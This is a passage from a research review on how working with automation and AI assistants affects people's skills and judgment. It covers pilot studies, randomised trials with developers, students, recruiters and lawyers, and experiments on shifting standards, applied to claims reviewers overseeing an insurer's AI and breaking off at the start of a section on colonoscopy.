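Casner and colleagues expected this split between manual and cognitive skill because Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer had found something similar in a study published in 1971. Casner and colleagues describe that study's participants as pilots, but Gardlin and Sitterley (1972) report in *Degradation of Learned Skills* that they were 26 undergraduates. The students took four hours of classes, flew the same mission five or ten times in a trainer, and returned after about four months without practice. Their procedural errors, as a share of all possible errors, rose by 16.5 percentage points for those with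 ten practice flights and 20.1 points for those with five. They controlled the aircraft only slightly less well, never enough to matter in operation, and needed two to four flights to regain their old level.

Later work is mostly consistent with this. Gawron (2019), in *The Doing*, describes a 1972 study by Sitterley and Berge in which people's control of a simulated spacecraft declined only moderately over three months, while their performance of procedures was clearly worse after one month. But Gawron also cites a 1978 study in which people showed no significant loss on an 83-step industrial painting procedure after 70 days.

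Gardlin and Sitterley doubted that manual and procedural tasks were different in kind. They thought the tasks differed mostly in how they were organised. Steering is continuous, so each movement leads into the next, but the steps of a procedure may have no obvious connection. If they were right, a thinking skill whose parts fit together could last as well as a manual one. The ability to decide an insurance claim might then last longer than the memory of a checklist, though none of these studies tested anything like it.

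Lubold, Finseth and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive Skill Degradation*, examined which thinking skills fade when pilots stop flying. They compared eight active airline pilots with eight who had been away for six to 12 months and eight away for 12 to 24 months. In a simulated flight from Phoenix to Los Angeles, collecting information, combining it and estimating seemed more vulnerable than predicting, planning and communicating. Pilots who had been away still knew what a normal flight should look like. They often knew what information they wanted but could not remember where the flight computer displayed it. One pilot in the group away longest described having "the comfort and confidence but not the performance."

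That pattern suggests that people may keep a standard longer than the ability to check whether it is being met. However, the groups were small, and the researchers inferred many of these skills from what pilots said as they flew.

### Planning flights with a calculator

Time away from work is an imperfect substitute for using automation, because people who use automation every day are still working. Lubold and colleagues cite an experiment by Volz and Dorneich (2020) that tested the effect of automation more directly. Volz and Dorneich taught students to work out headings, speeds and fuel use with a circular slide rule, until each student got every question right on a practice test. The 46 students who finished the study then did five sessions two weeks apart. Everyone used the slide rule in the first and last sessions. In the three middle sessions, one group kept using the slide rule, another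 used an automated version, and a third switched between the two.

| Group | Students | Correct in first session | Correct in last session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always by hand | 18 | 70% | 50% |
| Alternating | 12 | 83% | 47% |
| Automated in between | 16 | 77% | 37% |

The group that used automation lost 40 percentage points, twice as many as the group that always worked by hand, a statistically significant difference. The alternating group lost 36 points, which did not differ significantly from either. Using the automated tool evidently did not preserve the students' manual skill. But the study had no group that did nothing for eight weeks, so it cannot show whether using the tool was worse than not practising. The students were beginners and got no feedback after each session, which may be why even those who always worked by hand got worse.

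Before their experiment, Volz and Dorneich interviewed six pilots, who said that experience with these calculations teaches people to notice when a figure does not look right. The pilots thought this skill, a form of verification competence, would fade without practice. The experiment did not test that directly, because students had to produce answers themselves and were never given a wrong automated answer to catch.

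### How well hand-flying lasts

Other studies found weaker hand-flying skills. In *Diminishing Skills?* (Gillen, 2010), 30 airline pilots flew five basic manoeuvres without automation. They believed they had kept a high degree of skill, but they flew all five below the standard for a US airline transport pilot certificate. In a larger test, described in *Flying the Needles* (2016), 126 randomly selected airline pilots flew a landing approach by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, followed the landing path less accurately than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience did.

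These results partly reflect a finer measure. The long-haul study used the pilots' average distance from the ideal path, while Casner and colleagues counted a course error only when the instrument's needle had swung all the way to one side. A pilot in their study could lose a good deal of precision without registering an error. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a meta-analysis of 457 reports on skills with a physical component, found that people who stopped practising lost half their gains in accuracy after about six and a half months. Hand-flying therefore does fade, but the evidence still fits the narrower claim that it can stay usable while navigation and diagnosis go badly wrong. This means a pilot who handles the aircraft well may no longer be a good judge of where it is going.

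### From faulty instruments to owners' intent

Casner and colleagues had no comparison group of pilots who had always flown without automation, so they could not measure how much skill their 16 pilots had lost. Pilots may have always made some of these errors. Lubold and colleagues tested 24 pilots, some still flying and some who had been away. Half wrongly programmed a holding pattern, a loop that aircraft fly while they wait, and those still flying did no better than the others. If the study had tested only pilots who had been away, their errors would have looked like forgetting.

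The tests also go beyond the laboratory experiments behind the lumberjack effect, because these pilots had years of skill to lose. But every fault had a correct answer, and in two of the three failures a pilot could find it by looking at another instrument nearby. A claims handler reading the refusal about the kitchen floor has no such quick way to check what the owners would have decided. If about a third of experienced pilots did not visibly check a working altimeter, handlers may be even less likely to seek out a comparison that takes effort to find.

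The pilots' goals were also explicit, since their assigned altitudes and headings came from a chart or a controller. Nobody tested whether years of watching an autopilot had changed the pilots' idea of a well-flown approach. Such a change would be closer to that of a handler who has gradually come to find the AI's refusals reasonable.

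## Randomised experiments with AI assistants

The 747 pilots had all flown with automation for years, so nobody could say how well they would have done without it. Researchers can avoid this problem by randomly assigning people to work with or without an AI assistant, then giving everyone the same test without it. If the groups are large enough and few people drop out, a clear difference in scores is probably due to the assistant. In some of these tests people produce work and in others they check it, and an assistant can affect the two differently.

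### Developers learning an unfamiliar library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested this with 52 software developers, more than half of whom had at least seven years' experience. All wrote Python code every week, but none had used Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. A randomly chosen half could ask for help from an AI assistant that was able to write correct code for the whole exercise. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio, then took a quiz without AI.

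The quiz asked developers to find and diagnose errors, work out what a piece of code does, and explain the ideas behind the library. Shen and Tamkin chose these skills because people need them to supervise AI-written code. The quiz had no questions on writing code, so it came closer to testing whether developers could check code than whether they could write it.

Everyone with AI finished both programs, while four of the 26 developers without it ran out of time. But the AI group was not significantly faster on average, and it scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz. The paper reports this as a 17% difference, although 4.15 out of 27 is closer to 15%. The average developer without AI scored higher than roughly three-quarters of those with it.

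The gap was largest on the debugging questions and smallest on reading code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because developers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them alone. That is plausible, and the debugging gap matters for oversight because finding errors is much of a supervisor's job. However, Shen and Tamkin had not planned this comparison in advance, and a 14-question quiz provides little evidence about each skill separately.

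They also watched screen recordings and sorted the AI group by how people had used the assistant.

| How developers used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
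| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Began with questions, then handed over the second program | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The seven developers who asked only about concepts took less than three minutes longer than those who handed everything over, and they understood far more. But the developers chose how to use the assistant, so this result can't establish that asking for explanations protects understanding. The more curious or capable ones may have asked more questions and would have scored well anyway. The best score in the table also comes from only two people.

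### Failing to learn and forgetting

None of these developers knew Trio beforehand, so they had no knowledge of it to lose, but the AI group learned less than the other group. In the blog post *How does AI impact skill formation?*, Goedecke complained that people were treating the paper as proof that AI makes users "slower and dumber". The paper shows neither, because the AI group was no slower and the quiz covered only what people had learned in the previous half hour.

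A larger experiment, with nearly 1,000 high-school students, has the same limit. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (published in PNAS in 2025), Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) gave one group an ordinary chat assistant for maths practice, another an AI tutor that gave hints, and a third no AI. The sessions covered about 15% of the curriculum in each of three grades, according to an earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*. Practice scores were 48% higher with the chat assistant and 127% higher with the tutor than without AI. On a later exam without AI, students who had used the chat assistant scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI, while those who had used the tutor showed no such loss.

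Practice scores were therefore a poor guide to what students could do alone. But the exam tested only problem solving, so it cannot show whether the students were also worse at spotting a mistake in someone else's solution.

Whether workers have forgotten a skill or never learned it affects what an employer should do. At the insurer, a trainee who has let the AI settle every claim since joining may never have learned to recognise a doubtful claim, and needs teaching. A handler with 20 years' experience may only need some practice. But if experienced handlers retire and trainees never learn, as Bainbridge feared would happen in automated plants, an insurer could lose the skill altogether even though no one has forgotten it.

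Researchers have to start with people who can already do the task to show forgetting. The slide-rule experiment came closer to doing this, but its students had only just learned the method.

### Recruiters who read applications less closely

People can also miss errors that they have the skill to catch. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters for an hour each to decide which of 44 applicants to interview for a software job, based only on mathematical ability. He built the applications from an international survey that tested people's maths, so every decision had a right answer.

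The recruiters were randomly assigned either no AI or one that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or always. Those with an AI knew how accurate it was. After 12 practice applications, recruiters with the 85% system spent less time on each application than those with the 75% system and followed their AI's advice more often. Their judgments were also less accurate on a scale that took their confidence into account. They got fewer decisions right as well, but that difference was not statistically significant.

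Recruiters with either system still did better on average than those with no AI. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes a popular book in which Ethan Mollick wrongly says that recruiters with good AI made worse decisions than those with no AI. Mollick also says they became "less skilled in their own judgment", which the experiment could not test because recruiters kept their AI until the end.

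Dell’Acqua's mathematical model shows how people can do worse without losing any skill. Here is a simplified version. Suppose a right decision is worth 1 to the recruiter, and a recruiter who reads the application carefully always gets it right, at a cost in effort of *C*. Accepting the AI's advice takes no effort and is right with probability *a*. Then

value of reading carefully = 1 − C

value of accepting the advice = a

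If *C* is 0.2, reading carefully is worth 0.8, so a recruiter does better to read carefully when the AI is right 75% of the time and to accept its advice when it is right 85% of the time. The first recruiter makes no mistakes and the second gets 15% of decisions wrong, so the better AI leads to worse decisions even though both recruiters are equally skilled. A larger reward for accuracy would make the second recruiter read carefully again straight away, but it could not restore a lost skill.

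An experiment could distinguish saved effort from lost ability by adding a final stage in which all the recruiters judge the same applications without AI, are paid well for accuracy, and have their reading time recorded. If those who had used the better AI went back to reading closely and did as well as the rest, they had only been saving effort. If they read as closely as the rest but did worse, they had probably lost some ability, provided a test at the start had shown that the groups were equally skilled.

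### Short trials that take the AI away

People may try less hard after AI is removed, so a test without it may not measure ability alone. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports an experiment in which one group had AI for the first 12 fraction problems and then had to solve three without it. On those three, they got fewer right than the control group and skipped more. Someone who skips a problem may be unable to solve it, or may be unwilling to try after getting used to quick answers.

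The measured gap may also overstate the harm from AI. The researchers excluded people who could not do basic fractions, but people in the AI group could pass that check without the skill by submitting the AI's answers. More people also seem to have dropped out of the control group, and if those who left were struggling, the people who remained would have been stronger than average.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a similar gap for logic puzzles. In a final stage without AI, people who had asked for its help solved 3.42 items a minute, compared with 3.86 for those who had not. But the researchers randomised only what it cost to ask for help. People chose whether to ask for it, and slower solvers may have been more likely to do so.

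Some experiments find no harm. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), which proposes a way to test how well people check work after using AI, cites a 2024 study by Karny and colleagues in which AI helped people while they had it and made no detectable difference afterwards. Shen and Tamkin describe a similar result in which AI helped consultants without a technical background do data science. The consultants lost their new abilities when they lost the AI, which Wiles and colleagues compared to taking off an exoskeleton. These people learned little, but nothing suggests they ended up worse than they had started.

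A trial at the University of Minnesota involved 91 law students, according to La Gaceta's *La IA puede acelerar el trabajo jurídico*. One group used AI to summarise legal sources. Both groups then applied the law to a client's problem without AI, and those who had used it earlier wrote better answers. This surprised the researchers, who describe the trial in National Law Review's *Does AI Make Lawyers Worse at Thinking?* They think the AI group had better summaries to work from. If so, the better answers may have come from better notes rather than greater legal skill.

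In the last stage of that trial, everyone revised their memo with AI. Weak memos improved, but strong ones often got worse. This could mean that even good students misjudged quality and approved changes they should have rejected. But no comparison group revised without AI. Some unusually good first memos are partly luck, and the students who wrote them would tend to score lower the second time whatever tool they used.

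Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, cites a study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues in which call-centre workers who had used an AI assistant still handled chats faster during its outages than they had before they got it. This was not a randomised trial, and faster chats are not necessarily better, but the result suggests that people can learn from an assistant as they work.

### Patent lawyers after three months

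The trial closest to the insurer's situation lasted three months and tested people who already did the job. In *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?*, Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues (2026) studied patent lawyers, who write the documents that define what an invention covers. According to Market Business News' *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience*, 133 lawyers at 11 US firms took part and 91 completed everything. Lawyers given a custom AI drafting tool wrote drafts that scored 0.34 standard deviations higher than the other group's after 10 days and 0.38 higher after 90 days.

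At the end, everyone reviewed a patent application without AI. The Signal, a newsletter, reports that lawyers who had used AI scored 0.32 standard deviations higher on this review. The advantage came from those with at least seven years' experience, who scored 0.45 standard deviations higher, enough to move a lawyer from the middle of the group to about the top third. Junior lawyers showed no average gain but produced more strong reviews and more weak ones. Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?* describes the senior lawyers as having "stronger judgment" after 90 days.

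This is good but not conclusive evidence against the idea that regular AI use quickly ruins experts' ability to check work. Almost a third of the lawyers dropped out, and those who stayed may have differed between the groups. Google also paid for the study, supplied the tool and employs most of the researchers, and the firms draft patents for Google.

The way these lawyers used AI may also explain why they kept their skill. La Gaceta reports that, by their own estimates, the tool saved them about ten minutes on work that took 112, so they were still doing most of it themselves. A lawyer who gets a draft from an AI also has to correct it, and the final test asked for the same thing, so three months with the tool may have given senior lawyers extra practice at reviewing. If an insurer's AI sends refusal letters that no employee reads, its staff get no such practice.

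The result for junior lawyers is much weaker. According to a Korean summary of the paper, *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (2026), only 24 of them took the final test, and only seven of those had worked without AI. With groups that small, the margin of error is roughly 0.9 standard deviations either way, so the trial could have missed a substantial benefit or harm from AI. Yao reports that Autor and colleagues think AI speeds up learning for some junior lawyers and replaces it for others. That would explain the wider spread among those who had used AI, but the seven who hadn't could also have been unusually similar to one another by chance. Autor is still worried, and told Lichtenberg (2026), in *The economist behind the 'China shock' says AI is a paradoxical 'skill-disequalizer'*, that young professionals should "beware of the illusion of competence".

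### Size and length of the trials

| People | Time with AI | Test without AI | Result for people who had used AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 developers | Up to 35 minutes | Understanding and checking code | Worse |
| Nearly 1,000 high-school students | About 15% of a maths curriculum | Solving problems | Worse with a chat assistant, no such loss with a tutor |
| 91 law students | One task | Applying the law | Better |
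| 133 patent lawyers, of whom 91 finished | Three months | Reviewing a patent application | Better for seniors, unclear for juniors |
| 181 recruiters | One hour | None | Cannot show lost ability |

The two experiments that found harm tested people who were learning something new. The only one that followed practising professionals for months found a benefit for the experienced ones. This fits the idea that AI interferes more with learning a skill than with keeping it, but the experiments also differ in their tools, tasks and length, so the comparison is only suggestive. The experiment with professionals lasted three months, which may be too short to detect a decline that develops over a career. The best-known evidence of decline among experts comes from a study of doctors who routinely used AI, but that study did not assign the AI at random.

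A longer trial would also need a large test. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) proposes introducing AI to randomly chosen teams, measuring their expertise beforehand and periodically testing how well they find errors without it. A second randomised group could get extra training, to see whether this makes up for lost practice. A test with 100 faulty cases and 100 sound ones would be too small to reliably detect the decline from one period to the next, because it measures the square of a reviewer's sensitivity only to within about 0.8, and in the paper's illustration that value falls by 0.37 per period.

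The reviewer described earlier had a sensitivity of 2, which squares to 4. If the square fell by 0.37, sensitivity would drop to about 1.9, and the insurer could not distinguish that drop from chance with 200 files, where the error is 0.8. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so reducing it to 0.2 would take 16 times as many, or 3,200 files. Few reviewers would go through that many, so researchers would have to combine results from many people or wait for a larger decline.

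### Checking against someone's aims

In nearly all these trials, the right answer did not depend on what anybody wanted. Whether a program has a bug is a factual question, and Dell'Acqua told his recruiters to ignore everything except maths. The scoring in the patent trial depended most on what someone wanted. Its preregistered plan, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* (Autor, 2025), listed what independent raters would score, including how complete a draft was and how well it matched "patent objectives", so a lawyer could lose marks for a correct, well-written draft that protected the wrong thing.

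But this was one of five items, alongside legal strength, technical accuracy, strategic ambiguity and clarity. The raters were also outside experts applying professional standards. They could judge what a good patent needs, but not whether a particular client would prefer broad protection that a rival might challenge in court or narrow protection that would probably survive a challenge.

The insurer could run a more direct test. Its owners would privately decide a few hundred doubtful claims, including the one for the kitchen floor. Handlers would then be randomly assigned to work with or without AI for a year. Before and after that year, each handler would predict, without AI, how the owners had decided half of the claims, with a different half each time. If the handlers who had used AI got worse at predicting the decisions but still found factual errors as well as before, they would have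 lost evaluative judgment of intent and kept verification competence. The owners would need to decide some of the claims again at the end of the year, in case they had changed their minds.

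## Experiments on noticing gradual change and on shifting standards

A year-long trial at the insurer could show that handlers had become worse at predicting the owners' decisions without showing why. The handlers might have missed a change in the AI's refusals because each month's looked so much like the last month's. Or their idea of a fair refusal might have shifted along with the AI's refusals. The earlier calculation about moving reference points assumed that a reviewer's sense of normal follows what the reviewer sees. Psychologists have tested parts of that assumption, mostly with coins, dots and faces.

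### Slow changes in full view

People often miss a large change to a picture if it happens during a blink or a brief blank screen. Psychologists call this change blindness, and they used to attribute it to the interruption, which hides the flicker that would normally draw the eye. In *Change Blindness in the Absence of a Visual Disruption* (2000), Simons, Franconeri and Reimer made the changes gradually, over about 12 seconds, with no interruption. Viewers still missed many of them. In one experiment, they noticed fewer of these gradual changes than of changes made during an interruption.

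Viewers of a slow change therefore have to compare the picture with their memory of how it looked before. The insurer's reviewers are always in that position, because two refusals written a month apart concern different customers and different leaks, so there is no sudden visible difference when the AI becomes a little harsher. But reviewers can get January's files out of the archive, whereas the viewers could not go back to the first picture. People who deliberately compare old work with new may do much better than people who wait to notice a change.

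### Estimates of a jar of pennies

In *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, Gino and Bazerman (2009) asked whether people also overlook slow changes in someone else's honesty. In their first study, 76 people, most of them students, looked at pictures of a jar of pennies and approved or rejected an estimate of the money in it. To approve an estimate, they had to sign a statement that they honestly believed it was within 10% of the true amount.

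The jar held about $10 in all 16 rounds. Half the participants saw accurate estimates for ten rounds, then a jump to $14 in the eleventh. The other half saw estimates climb by about 40 cents a round, reaching $14 in the same round. From then on, both groups judged identical estimates.

| Round | Approved after a gradual rise | Approved after a sudden jump |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 26% | 3% |
| 12 | 61% | 24% |
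| 16 | 61% | 37% |
| Average, rounds 11 to 16 | 52% | 24% |

The gradual group approved the false estimates about twice as often. The sudden group also became more lenient within six rounds. Gino and Bazerman thought these people might have adapted to the inflated figures or begun to doubt their first reaction.

Approvers may not have believed every estimate they approved, because they earned 4% of each one and nothing for a rejection. One time in ten, a computer checked the estimate, and they paid a $5 fine if they had approved one that was more than 10% off. Approving a $14 estimate therefore paid 56 cents at an expected cost of 50 cents, so someone who knew it was false still gained an average of 6 cents. Gino and Bazerman chose these payments to imitate auditors' financial interest in pleasing the companies they check. In signal detection terms, the payments gave people a reason to raise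 their decision criterion, whatever their sensitivity.

In a second study, 74 people approved or rejected estimates for 12 rounds and then had to estimate the money themselves, a step meant to show what they really believed. The gradual group's estimates averaged $11.14 and the sudden group's $10.23. The slow rise seems to have raised people's own idea of how much the jar held, but only by about 90 cents. Anyone who thought it held $11.14 would have considered an estimate of $14 about 26% too high, far outside the margin they had to sign for.

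Even this measure did not cleanly capture what people believed, because they earned 8% of their own estimate if it fell within 10% of the truth, which rewarded guessing slightly high. Gino and Bazerman recognised that the gradual group might have thought it could get away with more. To address this, they ran two more studies, in one of which some participants were not paid for approving. They concluded that people had partly failed to notice the erosion.

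Another weakness of the comparison was that the sudden group might have rejected more estimates because it had better training. By round 11 it had seen ten pictures with correct figures underneath, which gave it ten chances to learn what $10 of pennies looks like. The gradual group had seen only three estimates within 10% of the truth, followed by seven increasingly wrong ones. A third group that saw $14 estimates from the start would have helped to show whether the slow rise made people lenient or the ten accurate rounds made them strict.

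### The failed replication

A direct replication of a representative study from the 2009 paper did not confirm the original results. Bazerman, who took part in the replication, reported this in February 2025 on Many Co-Authors, a website where Gino's co-authors record who collected the data for their joint papers. He wrote that he no longer stood by the paper's claims. He also recorded that Gino had taken part in collecting the data for all four studies and that he had never had access to the raw data.

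FORRT's *Journal of Experimental Social Psychology*, part of an online atlas of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the paper and marks it as failed. This is probably *Replication of Gino and Bazerman (2009, Study 1)* by Fong and colleagues, which FORRT's *Studies published in the 2020s* lists.

In *Clusterfake*, Data Colada, a group of behavioural scientists who scrutinise published research, began setting out its concerns about four other studies that Gino had co-written. Harvard Business School ran its own investigation, which concluded that Gino "committed research misconduct intentionally, knowingly, or recklessly" in four papers, according to The Atlantic. Gino denies any wrongdoing. In May 2025 the university's governing board revoked her tenure and ended her employment, according to GBH News' *In extremely rare move Harvard revokes tenure and cuts ties* (2025). The four papers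 date from 2012 to 2020, so Harvard's finding does not cover the jar of pennies experiment. The reasons to set that experiment aside are the failed replication and Bazerman's withdrawal of support.

The original difference was large, about 0.86 standard deviations in the number of approvals. If the true effect were that big, a new study with 76 people would have more than a 90% chance of detecting it. A failed replication can't prove that people notice slow changes as readily as sudden ones, because a much smaller effect could still exist, and finding it would take a larger experiment.

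### Auditors and executives

Auditors resemble the insurer's reviewers more than students looking at pennies do. In *Why financial executives do bad things*, Rose, Rose and colleagues (2021) tested whether a slide from minor indiscretions to misreporting earnings affects the people who do it and the people who check it. The financial executives in their first study were willing to misreport when the chief financial officer was kind to employees and relaxed about earnings, whether or not smaller misdeeds had come first. In a second study, auditors evaluated executives' decisions under the same conditions, and the gradual slide did not affect their evaluations either.

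The auditors' lack of reaction is not clearly good news, because it could mean either that they resisted being lulled or that they failed to heed a warning. If gradual worsening lulls people, as the pennies experiment suggested, the auditors should have become more lenient, and they did not. But a good auditor might treat a run of small misdeeds as a warning and look harder at what followed, and these auditors did not do that either.

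The auditors did assess a higher risk of fraud when the chief financial officer's tone was negative. Yet in the first study, a negative tone did not help executives move from minor indiscretions to misreporting. The auditors may have been looking for people with bad intentions, when the misreporting came from people who liked their boss and wanted to help the company. An insurer's reviewers could make a similar mistake if they looked for rude or careless refusal letters.

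People are sometimes more willing to do wrong in one abrupt step than gradually. PsyPost describes experiments by Köbis and colleagues in which players bidding for contracts could bribe an official. Some could gain a full advantage only in two steps, first by inviting the official to a banquet and later by paying for a holiday. Players were much more likely to bribe when they could do so in one step, although the total cost was the same. Other experiments on cheating have found that gradual change helps people slide into continuous dishonesty, so the question remains open. All of these players knew what they were doing, so their behaviour is a poor guide to value drift.

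There is therefore good evidence that people miss slow changes in what they see, but little evidence that they excuse bad decisions because the decisions worsened slowly. There is better evidence that people's standards shift.

### When clear cases become rare or common

In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Human Judgment* (2018), Levari, Gilbert and colleagues showed people dots one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. At first, half of the dots came from the blue end of the range. For some participants, the researchers then made blue dots rarer until they were 6% of the total. These participants began to call some dots blue that they had earlier called purple. This happened even when the researchers warned participants about the effect or paid them to stay consistent.

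The same thing happened with judgments that depended more on values. When threatening faces became rare, people began to see neutral faces as threatening. In another experiment, participants played members of a research ethics committee and decided which proposed studies to allow. As clearly unethical proposals became rare, participants rejected more of the innocuous ones.

Judges in these experiments became stricter as the cases they were looking for became rarer, but the insurer's bad refusals are becoming more common. Levari and colleagues also ran the dots experiment in that direction, and people's idea of blue narrowed as blue dots became more common. A reviewer who behaved this way would accept refusals in December that they would have considered unfair in January.

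Range–frequency theory, which the psychologist Allen Parducci developed in the 1960s, offers an explanation. It holds that people judge a case partly by its position between the two extremes they know and partly by how it ranks among the cases they have seen:

judged harshness = w × position in the range + (1 − w) × share of cases that are milder

Levari later argued, in *Range-frequency effects can explain and eliminate prevalence-induced concept change* (2022), that this accounts for the shifting concepts. Suppose an insurer's reviewer weights the two parts equally (*w* = 0.5) and objects to any refusal they judge harsher than 0.6. The range runs from 0 for a plainly fair refusal to 1 for an outrageous one.

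| Refusal | Position in the range | Share of cases that are milder | Judged harshness | Reviewer objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly harsh, in January | 0.6 | 80% | 0.70 | Yes |
| The same, after the AI has become harsher | 0.6 | 40% | 0.50 | No |
| Fairly mild, in January | 0.4 | 60% | 0.50 | No |
| The same, after the AI has become fairer | 0.4 | 90% | 0.65 | Yes |

The reviewer's rule and the two refusals stay the same, and only the surrounding files change. The reviewer passes a fairly harsh refusal when enough of the surrounding ones are also harsh, but objects to a mild one when none of the others are worse.

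This model is less alarming than the one in which a reviewer's sense of normal follows the drift without limit. Half of the judgment depends on the range, which stays the same as long as the reviewer remembers what an outrageous refusal looks like. A refusal at 0.9 would still score 0.70 when half of all the files were milder, so the reviewer would object to it. But the reviewer's standard would slip first on arguable cases, which are where this insurer's owners want to be generous. The numbers are invented, and reviewers who have seen only the AI's refusals may not have a fixed idea of the extremes.

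Another well-known finding seems to contradict Levari's, because people became less likely to report something as it became rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner gave people a task modelled on baggage screening. Searchers missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

Lyu, Levari and colleagues largely reconciled the two results in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (2021). People who learned after each answer whether they were right missed more examples of a category when it was rare, while people who didn't get that feedback widened the category. Claims reviewers rarely learn whether the owners would have agreed with them, so they are closer to the people in Levari's experiments. If an insurer did tell its reviewers the right answers, they might instead miss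 more bad refusals when those were rare, as baggage screeners do with rare items.

### Absorbing an AI's bias

The people in those experiments adjusted to the mix of cases they saw. People can also pick up a bias directly from an AI's answers. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024), Glickman and Sharot briefly showed people sets of 12 faces and asked whether the faces were, on average, more happy or more sad. The first group chose "sad" about 53% of the time, a slight bias. An AI trained on those answers exaggerated the bias, choosing "sad" about 65% of the time.

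A new group then worked with this AI. On each trial they gave their own answer, saw the AI's, and could change their mind. At first they chose "sad" about half the time. After working with the AI, they chose it in about 56% of their first answers, which they gave before seeing the AI's answer for that set of faces, so they had learned to judge more as it did. In a comparison where people saw other people's answers instead, their bias did not increase significantly.

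A rise of six percentage points is small for one person. But if an insurer's claims handlers all shifted that much, they would decide about 60 more of every 1,000 doubtful claims against the customer. Averaging their opinions would not cancel out the error, because they would all err in the same direction.

Glickman and Sharot also tested an accurate AI, and people who worked with it became better at estimating how many dots were moving to the right. People therefore seem to learn from an AI whether or not it is accurate. Those who worked with a biased AI underestimated how much it had influenced them, so asking handlers whether the system has changed their standards would probably not reveal much.

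One of their experiments used a task closer to social judgment. When the researchers asked Stable Diffusion, an image generator, for pictures of financial managers, it mostly produced pictures of white men. After seeing such pictures, people more often picked a white man as the person most likely to be a financial manager. They had only looked at the pictures, without checking the AI's work or taking its advice.

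Participants in these experiments made quick judgments of unfamiliar material and had no firm standard to lose. A claims handler with 20 years' experience might resist an AI's influence much better than someone looking at faces for half a second. But the handler reads the AI's refusals all day for months, and each refusal comes with reasons.

### Writing with an opinionated assistant

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues tested whether a biased writing assistant changes people's opinions. They had 1,506 people write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others received suggestions from GPT-3, an early large language model, set up to favour one side. People with the assistant were more likely to argue for the side it was set up to favour, and in a survey afterwards their own opinions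 had also shifted towards that side.

The effect was not limited to GPT-3, which is long out of date, or to that topic. In *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues*, Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues report two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people. Participants wrote about contested questions such as the death penalty while an assistant suggested biased completions for their sentences. Their attitudes again moved towards the position the suggestions favoured, and most did not notice the bias. Warning people about the bias beforehand did not prevent the shift, and telling them about it afterwards did not undo it.

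The experiments also found that writing with the assistant influenced people more than reading similar arguments as ordinary text. This may be because someone who accepts a suggestion puts the argument in their own name. If so, a handler who edits and signs the AI's refusal letters could be at greater risk than one who only reads them. The patent lawyers who corrected AI drafts may have picked up the AI's preferences in the same way, but their trial did not measure this.

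No fact settles an opinion about the death penalty, so it resembles an owner's standard more than a guess about a jar of pennies does. But the participants gave their own opinions, whereas a handler has to apply the owners' standard. A handler could come to think that the landlord with forty uninspected flats deserves nothing and still know that the owners would pay. The writing experiments did not test whether people can keep those two judgments separate. They also measured attitudes soon after a single session, so the shift might fade within days, or it might build up in people who use an assistant every day. The question also matters outside claims departments, because many people now ask chatbots for value judgments directly.

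### Reviewers who see only the AI's decisions

A reviewer who reads only the AI's refusals is exposed to both kinds of influence at once, because the system under review supplies both the files that shape the reviewer's sense of what is usual and the reasons for refusing. If the AI becomes harsher, any given refusal ranks lower in harshness, and the reviewer also gets more practice reading arguments for refusing. None of the experiments combined the two influences, so nobody knows whether their effects would add up.

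Having reviewers decide before they see the AI's answer is sensible, but Glickman and Sharot's result suggests it is not enough. Their participants always answered first, and their first answers still drifted because they saw the AI's answer afterwards every time. The insurer would do better to have handlers decide some claims without ever learning what the AI would have done. Even that might not fully protect a handler who spends the rest of the week on the AI's files.

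Warning reviewers also looks like a weak remedy. Warnings failed in both the blue-dot and writing-assistant experiments, where people seem to have been unable to correct for an influence they could not notice.

A more promising approach would be for the insurer to mix claims from before the AI arrived, along with some decisions the owners had made themselves, into each month's files. The reviewers' sense of what is usual would then no longer depend only on the system. This follows from range–frequency theory, though an experiment with coloured dots is very different from reviewing claims. The old files would have to look like new ones, or reviewers would learn to treat them separately.

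The insurer could also use the same files as a test. If several handlers rejected a set of harsh refusals in January, it could give them the same refusals in December with the names and dates changed. If the handlers now approve many of them, their standard has probably moved or they have become more reluctant to object. If they still reject them but approve new refusals that the owners consider equally harsh, their standard has not changed, and the problem is something about the new letters, such as more persuasive reasons. Handlers might remember a case as unusual as the rotted kitchen floor, so the insurer would need to use fairly ordinary claims.

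## Field observation and surveys of people who work with AI

The experiments on shifting standards were short, and the participants did not judge dots or faces professionally. Researchers in Poland compared what doctors whose work depends on recognising growths in the bowel found before and after AI became part of their routine.

### Colonoscopies without AI in Poland

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which they find at least one. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

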